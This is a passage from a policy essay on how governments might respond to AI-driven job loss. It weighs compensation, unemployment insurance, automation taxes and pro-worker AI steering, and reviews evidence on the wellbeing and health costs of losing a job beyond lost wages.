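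The choice of tax also matters in the one calculation that uses data from a real wave of automation. *Generalized compensation principle* (Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2023) uses estimates of how industrial robots changed American wages between 1990 and 2007, when firms added about one robot per thousand workers. Wages fell by 0.76% for workers at the 10th percentile of pay and rose by 0.06% for those at the 85th. The paper calculates that changing income taxes to leave every worker as well off as before would leave the government $145 short per worker. This suggests that the winners gained too little to compensate the losers, but firms in the model make no profits, so the government can tax only the few gains that appear in wages. The deficit is therefore weak evidence that the winners as a whole could not pay, though it is a good reason not to fund compensation from wages alone.

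An employer's saving is also not the same as a gain for society. Suppose the clerk on $40,000 a year, whose employer saves $30,000 by replacing her with software, finds another job at $32,000. She loses $8,000, and the firm's gain covers this almost four times over. But if she never works again and her free time is worth nothing to her, she loses $40,000, which the firm's gain could not cover even if all of it reached her. The same work gets done, but she no longer does anything useful. Automation leaves something to share only if the people it replaces do other useful work or value their time off, or if cheaper software lets firms produce more. The second premise is therefore much safer when other jobs are plentiful than when paid work is generally scarce, unless output is growing fast.

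The test also has a technical flaw. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that when a change alters the mix of goods an economy produces, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. This problem goes away if the winners actually compensate everyone who loses, because then nobody is worse off and nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. An argument for direct protection therefore depends on compensation being paid, which Kaldor's test did not require.

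### Why not tax the machines as well?

Even a government that could afford full compensation might want to tax the software too, so that fewer people needed help. The classic argument against this is in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), by Diamond and Mirrlees. They considered a government that wants to redistribute income but can't charge each person a fixed amount tailored to their circumstances. It has to tax what people buy and sell, including their labour, and these taxes distort people's choices. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, in a wide range of cases, the government still shouldn't distort how firms produce things. The economy should produce as much as its resources and technology allow, which economists call production efficiency.

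The core of the proof is that if the best available policy left some productive capacity unused, the government could pay everyone a slightly larger flat sum. People would buy slightly more, and firms could supply it from the unused capacity. Everyone would be better off, so the original policy can't have been the best one. The result implies that if AI software can run a reception desk with fewer resources than a receptionist, a government should let it, and help the receptionist through taxes and benefits.

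The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The government can tax every good and every kind of labour, and sets each rate at its best level.
- Nobody keeps untaxed pure profits, meaning profits beyond a normal return on investment.
- Firms are too small to influence prices.
- Production does no direct harm to bystanders.

None of these describes the AI industry well. No country sets one tax rate for receptionists and another for managers, a few companies dominate the supply of the best models, and they may earn large profits that governments tax only in part. The theorem also has known exceptions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that automate so much that workers and owners both lose, and Jacquet and Lehmann question the theorem in the case of AI and robotics. The theorem is still useful in practice because it implies that supporters of a brake should be able to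 name either the tax that the government can't levy or the market failure that the brake corrects.

### From affordable to paid

Jackson and Kanik compare two targets for compensating workers whom AI can replace. The first is to keep their living standards where they were before AI. The necessary tax rate on the people who build AI first rises and later falls, because a small share of a much larger income is eventually enough. A receptionist might reasonably feel that this target leaves her behind, since everyone around her is getting richer. The second target is for everyone to gain in proportion, which requires a tax rate that keeps rising as AI improves. Both results assume that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, so taxing income doesn't reduce the amount earned.

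Both targets also measure loss only in money. Anthropic accepts that financial support is necessary but not sufficient. In Project Syndicate's *The Future of Work in the AI Era*, the law professor Eric Posner doubts that any policy could protect people from the alienation that follows sudden, widespread job loss.

The fourth premise is the one most likely to fail in practice. If a government allows automation but does not compensate workers, the country is richer but the receptionist is worse off than if the government had banned the software. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that it is rational for people to oppose a technology when they expect to lose from it without compensation. Ayres and colleagues hope that politicians would find it hard to cut a benefit that most voters receive, although a future government could still change the terms. Creating the benefit may also be difficult. In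 a poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the response to AI unemployment to be "creating good-paying jobs" and 17% wanted direct income support.

### Help whatever the cause

Some proposals would reserve help for people who lose their jobs to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*, for example, calls for "AI Displacement Insurance" that would provide financial support and retraining. Limiting help this way makes some sense, because voters might fund more generous help for these workers than for everyone out of work.

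Deciding who qualifies is difficult because researchers still have no reliable test of whether AI caused a job loss. Suppose a medical practice buys booking software in March, sees its patient numbers fall in June and dismisses a receptionist in September. Even the practice may not know whether she would have kept her job without the software, and she would have to prove her case with records the practice holds.

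People who lose work to AI are also a small share of those who become unemployed. Bruenig wrote in 2023 for the People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, that people in the US move from employment into unemployment about 20 million times in a typical year. Companies blamed AI for about 142,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. The two figures measure different things, but on a rough comparison, an AI-only scheme would have to pick out about one case in 140, and the other 139 people would need income just as much. Bruenig proposes giving all of them cash while they are out of work, help with finding or training for a new job, and perhaps wage insurance, which covers part of the gap if the new job pays less.

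Targeting can also go wrong because nobody knows whom AI will affect next. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that about a decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more radiologists. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it. The magazine warns against "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", a reference to an American programme for workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It favours repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, which already covers every industry but leaves many people out.

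Insurance that covers job loss from any cause costs more in total than insurance that covers only job loss from AI, because it covers more people. A government that thinks AI companies should pay can still tax them without requiring claimants to prove that they lost their jobs to AI. Neither kind of insurance covers graduates who have never been hired.

### Insurance that people would have chosen

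So far the case rests on affordability and convenience, which do not explain why the winners owe the losers anything. Korinek and Stiglitz offer a reason that even admirers of free markets might accept. If people could choose insurance before knowing whether they would become AI entrepreneurs or clerks, most would agree to a contract under which the entrepreneurs pay the clerks if machines make clerks' labour cheap. With perfect insurance markets, such contracts would already exist and nobody would lose from new technology. On this view, a government that compensates displaced workers is supplying insurance that an ideal market would have sold, rather than interfering with the market.

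Actual markets do not sell this insurance, for good reasons. By the time people could describe AI well enough to put it in a contract, the risk was already real and the premium would have been high. The natural sellers would be the innovators, who know far more than the buyers about what is coming. If they agreed to hand over all their gains, they would have little reason to innovate. This weaker incentive would limit how much cover people chose even in the thought experiment, since full insurance would shrink the gains that pay for it.

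The thought experiment shows more convincingly that compensation is a reasonable rule than that any individual owes it. An entrepreneur might object that a hypothetical contract does not bind her as a real one would. But the thought experiment does support compensating people whatever the cause of their job loss, because a person who did not know her future would want to insure her livelihood and would care little whether she lost it to software or to a bankruptcy.

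International law takes a similar approach. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to security in unemployment and in any other loss of livelihood beyond a person's control. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, made the right to social security a legal obligation, though states may fulfil it gradually and within their available resources. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Under the International Labour Organization's main convention on social security, countries that accept the section on unemployment must pay a typical worker at least 45% of former earnings, but may stop after 13 weeks in a year. These rules oblige many governments to provide a minimum income after a job loss from any cause, but they fall well short of a right to full compensation. For example, they would not require a country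 to top up a displaced clerk's wages for the rest of her career.

### The view that growth is enough

Other people accept that AI will displace workers but deny that this requires a special response. Past technologies destroyed jobs, but economies grew and new jobs appeared. The Argument notes that industrial robots reduced American employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment, because most people found other work. *Dem policymakers plan to exploit AI job fears*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that nobody knows how many jobs AI has cost, that unemployment is low, and that the US government already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 means-tested programmes. The institute therefore urges humility, and worries that a new scheme would repeat the fraud that plagued a pandemic benefit.

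This is a good argument against announcing a permanent national emergency with unemployment at 4.0%, but not against protecting displaced workers, because a low average can hide serious harm to individuals. The Argument itself cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on American telephone operators, who lost their jobs to automatic switching in the last century. Later generations found other work, but the women who were operators at the time suffered lasting harm. AI has so far had nearly the opposite effect, as young applicants are losing ground while experienced staff keep their jobs, so newcomers may not adapt as easily this time. Means-tested programmes can also turn away a displaced receptionist whose husband works.

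Growth also doesn't ensure that the gains reach her. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that if AI could do every valuable task better than people, growth would speed up but most of the benefit would go to a narrow group. Wages spread income fairly widely because everyone has one brain to work with, whereas a few people own most of the capital. On a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), American inequality is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. As income shifts from workers to owners, its distribution becomes more like that of shares. But growth could be enough if AI remains a tool that needs people to use it, because Growiec and colleagues find that workers then keep a stable portion of income.

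A government can repair its unemployment insurance before it knows how quickly new jobs will appear. If they appear as quickly as optimists expect, few people will claim benefits and the repairs will cost little. If they don't, a government that waited will have to design a scheme in a hurry, as the US did in the pandemic. This reasoning doesn't apply to a universal basic income, which costs as much in good years as in bad ones.

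## When taxing or steering automation does what payments cannot

A government that relies on compensation lets firms automate freely and then helps the people who lose out. Diamond and Mirrlees's result on production efficiency supports this approach, but only if the government can tax each kind of labour at its own rate. In later economic models, a tax that slows automation can do something the usual payments don't when the government can't set those separate rates, when displaced workers can't borrow, or when one firm's layoffs leave other firms with fewer customers. The recommended taxes vary widely, from 1% of a robot's value to more than $20,000 a year per job.

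### When income tax cannot find the losers

Suppose a receptionist earns $20 an hour and a manager earns $100. The government wants to help receptionists, but it sees only what people earn in a year, so it has to treat everyone on $40,000 alike. The receptionist works 2,000 hours to earn that much, but the manager could earn it in 400, collect the same help and take the rest of the year off. More generous help would lead more managers to do this, which limits how much the government can give.

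*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) shows that a tax on robots can loosen this limit. Robots in the paper's model replace workers in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive, so taxing them narrows the gap in hourly pay between the two groups. Managers then have less to gain from cutting their hours, and the government can give routine workers more. Automation raises output and total tax revenue in the model, so this case for a robot tax differs from Bill Gates's, which is that the tax should replace lost revenue.

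A 2020 revision of the paper puts the best US robot tax at 5.1% for the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% for the next and 0.6% for the one after that. The tax then falls to zero because the workers who chose routine jobs before automation have retired. Younger people can still choose other occupations, and too much help for routine workers would weaken their reason to do so. The assumption that young people can avoid automation by choosing a different occupation fits AI badly. A student who chose software development in 2018 was avoiding routine work, but young developers are now among those whose job prospects are worsening. The plan is also hard to stick to, since in every later decade the government would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was then in routine work.

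*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) starts from the same limit on income tax but assumes much less about how robots and workers combine in production. It shows that to set the tax, a government mainly needs to know how robots change wages at each level of the pay distribution. Using American evidence on industrial robots, Costinot and Werning estimate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to the MIT news article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). In that article, Werning says supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then adds less to inequality.

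A tax of this size would rarely save a job, because it would change only decisions where the worker and the technology cost nearly the same. If an employer saves $30,000 a year by replacing a clerk with $10,000 software, a 3.7% tax would add $370 to the cost. The argument for a tax also depends on whom the technology replaces. Industrial robots mostly lowered the pay of people who already earned little. If AI mainly lowered the pay of lawyers and programmers, a tax on it could widen inequality, and the same reasoning might support a subsidy.

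### Workers who cannot borrow

A displaced receptionist's income might fall to $15,000 while she retrains and then recover to $36,000. She would like to borrow against the later income, but few banks lend to someone without a job, so she cuts her spending until her income recovers.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms then automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that does not care about inequality. A firm weighs present costs against future profits at the market interest rate. The receptionist would pay more than that rate to borrow now, but no one will lend to her. The firm has no reason to consider this, though slower automation would leave her with more income in the years when she needs it most. In the simplest version of the model, a tax on automation combined with help for workers who change occupation makes displaced workers better off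 and nobody worse off.

In a richer model that Beraja and Zorzi fit to American data, some people do lose from a tax on automation. The best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With it, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. An earlier draft of their paper put it at 4%, so the result is sensitive to details of the model.

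If the government gave or lent displaced workers enough to get through the bad years, there would be no reason for the tax. The model already includes ordinary unemployment benefits, which are not enough. To help displaced workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to give them an average of about $20,000 each in wage supplements. A worker who would have earned $40,000 a year would lose that much in a little over three years, based on the losses Couch and Placzek found in Connecticut. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for workers who lose their jobs to trade. The case for this tax is therefore strongest in countries that are unwilling to spend that much.

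### When layoffs cost other firms their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap*, published in March 2026, makes a more radical argument: firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits. Displaced workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on firms other than the one that dismissed them. The paper writes the spending lost per automated job as

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here *w* is the worker's wage and η is the share of lost pay she recovers through a new job, benefits or other sources. λ is the share of income that workers spend on their own industry's products, a much narrower measure than the share they spend in total.

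Take a wage of $50,000, λ of 0.8, η of 0.4 and ten identical firms. The worker loses $30,000 of income and the industry loses 80% of that, or $24,000 in sales. The firm that dismissed her bears a tenth of this, $2,400, and its nine rivals bear the other $21,600. Leaving aside the cost of installing the AI, the firm automates whenever that saves it more than $2,400:

| Saving per automated job | Gain to a firm from automating one job | Result for each firm if all ten automate one |
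|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −$400 | −$22,000 |
| $15,000 | $12,600 | −$9,000 |
| $30,000 | $27,600 | $6,000 |

In the middle row, every firm gains $12,600 by automating, whatever the others do, yet all ten end up $9,000 worse off when they all automate. Even if they all foresee this, a firm that holds back still loses customers because of its rivals' layoffs and gives up its own saving. In the bottom row, AI saves so much that the firms gain even when they all automate, although the workers still lose.

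If each further task is harder to automate than the last, firms stop short of full automation. If automating a job saves a firm *s* but reduces sales across all *N* firms by a total of *ℓ*, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. Their combined profits would be highest at (s − ℓ)/k. The excess, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms and is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss of sales.

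A λ of 0.8 is very high for a single industry. Even the 0.5 in the paper's own example is high, since receptionists don't spend half their pay at medical practices. If they spent 5%, each lost job would cost the practices $1,500 in sales, and the trap would arise only if AI saved less than that per job. The paper argues that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but across a whole economy the owners' spending counts too. If AI saves $30,000 per job and owners spend 80% of it on the same firms' products, they replace all $24,000 in lost sales. If AI saves only $15,000, they can't replace those sales even by spending all of it.

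Another weakness is that the basic model holds output constant. When demand falls, firms sell the same quantity at lower prices. Customers outside the industry benefit, but the paper leaves out their gain because it counts only wages and profits. The paper also offers no evidence that the trap has occurred anywhere. According to the paper, one sign would be profits falling while firms lay off many workers, especially in industries with many competitors, but displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to show this.

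### Which remedies close the gap

*The AI Layoff Trap* goes through six remedies and asks whether each would stop firms from automating more than is good for them jointly:

| Remedy | Closes the gap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, wage insurance or severance pay | Partly | Displaced workers recover more of their pay and spend it |
| Universal basic income | No | The payment is the same whether or not a firm automates |
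| Tax on profits | No | The choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it |
| Profit shares for workers | Partly | Some of the profit returns to firms as sales |
| Agreements between firms | No | Each firm earns more by breaking the agreement |
| Tax per automated job | Yes | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

Under the paper's own formula, direct protection reduces this problem if it goes to the people who lost their jobs, although the paper's summary says that only the tax works. If η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover, rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the lost sales halve to $12,000. If workers recover all their pay, both the loss and the gap are zero. A basic income doesn't reduce the problem and could make it slightly worse by attracting more firms into the industry. Full recovery would be hard to achieve, since even the Danish and Swedish workers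 in Bertheau's study lost some earnings, and a benefit that replaced every lost dollar would weaken people's reason to look for better work.

The tax that closes the gap equals the sales that rivals lose, or $21,600 a year for each automated job in the example. That is more than twice the price of the clerk's software. If λ were 0.05 instead of 0.8, the tax would be $1,350. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between such numbers, and a government that set the tax at $21,600 when the true figure was $1,350 would block much useful automation. The revenue could pay for retraining or wage insurance, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed.

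### Tools that make skills worth more

Payments can replace a receptionist's wages, but they don't make her skills more valuable to employers. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use "pro-worker" to describe AI tools that make workers' skills more valuable, and they want governments to encourage such tools.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States. The first gives instructions so complete that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who still makes the decisions. It helps her with difficult faults but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third prepares aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, which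 almost nobody does yet. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the third clearly good for workers, because it creates work that needs new expertise without making anyone else's less scarce.

In a medical practice, software that answers the phone resembles the first tool. An AI assistant that let the receptionist do some of a nurse's work could raise the receptionist's pay at the nurse's expense. One that helped the receptionist contest rejected insurance claims the practice had never had time to pursue would create new work.

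More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940, but this new work has not reliably gone to the people who needed it. After 1980, automation mainly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more education. So a government that steered AI well would still have to support displaced clerks.

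Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may not buy pro-worker tools unprompted, even if the tools are useful. AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and many of their researchers think the field's highest goal is to build machines that outdo people at everything. Managers may also automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, even when this wastes resources.

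Suppose a firm pays an experienced worker $60,000, she could earn only $40,000 elsewhere, and AI can do her job for $50,000. The firm saves $10,000 by replacing her. But the economy now spends $50,000 on AI to free a worker who produces $40,000 in her next job, so it is $10,000 poorer. She loses $20,000, so the firm could not fully compensate her even with everything it saved. Stopping this kind of automation does not reduce output, so the second premise of the case for relying on protection alone is false in this case.

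It is unclear how common such cases are. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms neglect pro-worker AI, but they call this an informal assessment. The French company Schneider Electric has a tool that reportedly halves the time its engineers need for maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform, where couriers with hearing impairments got worse reviews because they had to phone customers. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tended to work longer hours and stay longer, began to outperform the others. The chatbot removed an obstacle for people who already had the skills. This is valuable, but it is not the new kind of work that is most valuable in the theory.

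Most of the nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose would not tax automation. In the most practical one, governments would use money they already spend to favour tools that help workers such as nurses and teachers do more. They could do this because public insurance covers 43% of American health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. A 2009 law set a precedent by rewarding hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalising those that didn't. The share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

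The other proposals include research grants, prizes, tougher competition policy, a say for workers in how firms use AI, and legal protection for employees whose expertise firms use to train it. Acemoglu and colleagues would also loosen the state licensing laws that reserve tasks for licensed professionals, so that nurses with good tools could do some of doctors' work. They would also tax hiring and software equally. The US now taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to replace them, so even someone who opposes a special tax on automation could support this change.

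### What an automation tax would count

A tax per automated job requires officials to decide which jobs AI has replaced, and they would have no better test for this than for deciding who qualifies for AI-only insurance. They would also have to decide how to treat new firms. A practice that opens with booking software and never hires a receptionist has displaced nobody, but if it paid no tax, it would have an advantage over an older practice that had replaced its receptionists.

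*The AI Layoff Trap* suggests that tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll records, purchasing records and audits. It also points out that an imprecise tax can still help if it is roughly the right size, because it reduces the largest mistakes, which do the most harm. But this doesn't help officials who cannot tell whether a tool replaces workers or assists them.

Governments could tax something easier to measure than automation, such as computing power, electricity or spending on AI services, but such a tax wouldn't distinguish software that replaces a mechanic from software that helps her. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) favours AI taxes in general but warns that businesses would change what they do to avoid whatever is taxed. For example, a tax on training AI models could lead a firm to use a standard model instead of adapting one to its own needs.

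Existing measures avoid much of this difficulty by being narrow. Nevada taxes autonomous vehicles, and South Korea's "robot tax" was a cut in a tax credit for firms that invest in automation. Reducing a subsidy for equipment is much easier than taxing every job that software takes over. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the Korean policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

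### Firms that leave and officials who choose badly

AI services cross borders more easily than factory robots do. If one country charged $21,600 for each automated job, its firms could buy customer service from a company abroad that used the same AI and paid no tax. The workers would lose their jobs anyway, and the government would collect nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* accepts that a single country's tax could push automation offshore, and suggests international agreements or import charges like those some governments apply to carbon. Work that has to happen on site, such as cleaning a hospital, is harder to move, but taxing the automation of only this work would leave most office jobs unprotected.

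Lobbying could also keep a tax in place after it is no longer needed. Rebelo and colleagues, and Beraja and Zorzi, recommend taxes that shrink to zero within about three decades, but workers and firms that had come to depend on the protection would have strong reason to lobby to keep it. Faivre and Cen expect lobbying while legislators are still designing the tax, when large companies could win exemptions that smaller rivals don't get.

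Steering is even harder for officials because they would have to predict which tools will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that the US government lacks the expertise. About 70% of new American PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also worry that public funding could sustain weak products, so they prefer prizes to ordinary contracts, though they doubt that the many failures a real competition produces would be politically acceptable in the US.

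Their programme also assumes that people will remain better than AI at much expert work for a long time. They wrote in February 2026 that machines able to replace experts in general were still far off, but AI has improved a lot since then. If AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do, creating new tasks will not create many jobs. Steering is therefore better suited to a lasting decline in some occupations than to a general shortage of paid work.

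Even if a government subsidizes the right technology, employers may not use it as intended. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that both use much the same technology. An employer could accept a subsidy for the assistant and later use it the way Amazon uses its app. Acemoglu and colleagues say they cannot predict which use will prevail.

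## What people lose with a job besides pay

Better tools and taxes on automation can reduce the number of people who lose work to AI, but not to zero. The case for relying on compensation assumes that it can make up for what the remaining people lose, which economists usually measure in wages. If a displaced receptionist earns $8,000 a year less and the government sends her $8,000 a year, the payment replaces her lost wages, but she may still be worse off, depending on what else the job gave her.

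*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who live without an ordinary job or could afford to, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and spouses who depend on a partner's income. The four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of AI that could displace workers. They chose the studies by judgement instead of a fixed protocol and left out trials of basic income. The review is a good guide to the primary studies, but its conclusion that cash alone is "highly insufficient" therefore needs checking against them.

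### Four measures that can disagree

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, and no single question measures all of it. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people to score from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. These scores measure life satisfaction, sense of purpose and daily mood. Researchers measure health with screening questionnaires, hospital records and death registers.

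| Measure | What it captures | What tends to happen after losing a job |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | A judgement of one's life as a whole | Falls, and stays low while unemployment lasts |
| Daily mood | Feelings during the day, such as happiness or stress | Often changes little, though the evidence is mixed |
| Sense of purpose | Whether one's activities seem worthwhile | Less certain; retirement lowers it slightly on average |
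| Health | Mental and physical illness, and death | Worsens, sometimes for many years |

Life satisfaction and mood can diverge because many people do not enjoy much of their working day. A receptionist who has lost her job might spend the morning seeing a friend instead of dealing with impatient patients, and feel better for it. But when a survey asks about her life as a whole, she thinks of the job she no longer has and gives a lower score. Chan and colleagues cite research in which employed and unemployed people reported much the same average mood, although the unemployed were far less satisfied with their lives.

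*Job displacement and subjective well-being*, which used American time-use data, found that women who had lost a job had lower daily mood, by similar amounts whether their workplace had closed or their employer had laid them off. The study compared different people at one point in time, so some of these women may have been less happy even before they lost their jobs.

### Jahoda and Fryer on why unemployment hurts

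The best-known theory of what a job provides besides pay grew out of a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families depended on one textile factory. The factory closed at the start of the Depression, and in the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there to study how people were living. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many books from the library. One woman told the researchers that nothing would make her happier than returning to the factory, and not only for the pay, because shut in alone at home "one isn't really alive."

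Jahoda later argued that a job has one manifest benefit, pay, and five latent ones: structure to the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a part in some shared purpose. Few people take a job for the latent benefits, such as a reason to get up at seven, but the job provides them anyway. In her view, unemployed people are distressed mainly because they lose these benefits.

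The psychologist David Fryer thought the main cause of the harm was lost income. Someone short of money cannot plan, and so loses control over her future. A receptionist who doesn't know whether she can pay the rent in March will not sign up for a course that starts in April. A generous and dependable benefit would undo most of the harm if Fryer is right, but much of it would remain if Jahoda is.

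Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, tested the two theories by surveying 248 unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain was the best predictor of their wellbeing, which favours Fryer. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted wellbeing, which favours Jahoda, but social contact and regular activity did not. Hoare and Machin (2006), in *Maintaining wellbeing during unemployment*, surveyed 371 unemployed people in Queensland. The five latent benefits together explained 13% of the variation in psychological distress, and time structure mattered most.

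Both surveys recorded people's circumstances at a single moment, so they can't establish what caused what. Depression itself may make someone's days feel unstructured and her bills frightening.

The weak result for social contact is surprising, but other studies have had similar results. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed Europeans do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some see more of them. They do give up clubs and expensive outings, largely because they are short of money. A cash benefit could help them resume some of these activities.

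### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

The cleanest way to separate a job from its pay is to give some people both and others only the money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this with 745 Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar for camps in Bangladesh, where they may not legally take formal jobs. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire. The researchers divided 149 blocks of the camps at random into three groups for eight weeks:

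| Group | Blocks | What people did | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | A five-minute survey each week | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | 33 | The same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | 83 | The same survey, and a job on about three days a week | About 450 taka |

The researchers estimated that 450 taka a week at least doubled what a refugee could consume. The job took about two and a half hours a day. Workers walked around the block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing, so that aid organisations could learn how refugees spend their time. Supervisors checked the sheets for mistakes and could withhold pay for repeated bad work, but rarely did.

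The main outcome was an index of seven measures: depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Work raised the index by 0.21 units relative to the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of people with depression was ten percentage points lower in the work group than in the control group. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the Bangladesh camps. The workers also reported fewer days of illness, did better on memory and arithmetic tests, and took more risks in a game played for real money.

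Only life satisfaction rose significantly in both the cash group and the work group. A government that measured nothing else might have concluded that cash did roughly as well as a job.

After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week at a wage that might be zero. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka to answer a short survey instead. This was more than a day's pay and about as much as the average refugee had in savings, but most still preferred the unpaid work. Those who did made up 55% of all the workers according to the working paper, and 66% according to the abstract of the journal version.

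The evidence did not support several plausible explanations for the benefit. A certificate that might have helped with future jobs made no difference, and neither did a calendar showing each worker's schedule in advance. The workers did not spend their money differently from the cash group, and the rest of their day was similar. Their wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each extra day since they had last worked, so doing the job seems to have mattered as well as having one.

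The best-supported explanation is that work changed how people saw their place in the family. Men rated their own value to their families higher when they worked and lower when they received only cash, and their depression scores worsened slightly with cash alone. Women improved modestly with either cash or work, and both strengthened their belief in their right to make household decisions. The differences between men and women are only suggestive, since women were less than a third of the sample and took part only if their husbands agreed.

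Hussam and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against applying its results elsewhere. The refugees had survived mass violence and had few other ways to spend their time. Their job was light and part-time, with a considerate employer. The experiment also tested the effect of gaining a job, which is not the exact reverse of losing one. Still, it shows that a job can have value well beyond its pay even for people who are desperately short of money, whom cash might be expected to help most.

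### Illness and death after layoffs

Employers who choose whom to lay off may pick workers who are already ill, which makes it hard to tell whether job loss damages health. When a whole plant closes, healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together. Browning and Heinesen (2012) therefore studied plant closures in *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization*, using records from 1980 to 2006 on men in Denmark with steady work histories. Losing a job raised the risk of death, including death from circulatory disease and suicide. It also led to more deaths and hospital stays from traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness. Chan and colleagues report that mortality in this study was 79% higher in the year of displacement and still 11% higher twenty years later.

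These are increases in a small risk. If two in every 1,000 such men would otherwise have died in a given year, a 79% increase means 3.6 deaths instead of two. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) found that older men in the Netherlands whose firms closed suddenly were 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years, or six extra deaths per 1,000 men. It also found evidence that stress was partly responsible. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) examined every workplace closure in Sweden in 1987 and 1988 and found that men's risk of death rose by 44% over the first four years.

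Denmark has a strong welfare state, and displaced workers there lose much less in earnings than those in southern Europe, yet its benefits did not prevent the extra deaths. But Chan and colleagues also cite good evidence that money helps. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference to the Europeans, presumably because the state already gave them that protection. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits weaken the link between unemployment and suicide.

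The Danish figures should not be applied directly to American workers who are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. Browning and Heinesen studied men, but most of these workers are women. Across many studies, losing work does less psychological damage to women than to men. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because women face less pressure to do paid work and more often have a recognised role outside it.

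The harm can also outlast unemployment. Several studies have found that people who were once unemployed remain less satisfied or in worse mental health after they return to work, an effect researchers call scarring. A recent American study with improved methods cast doubt on this, but a German study using the same methods found the effect lasted at least five years after people found new jobs. Scarring may be worst for people who are unemployed when young, and hiring in occupations exposed to AI has fallen most for young people.

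### Lottery winners, retirees and the power of choice

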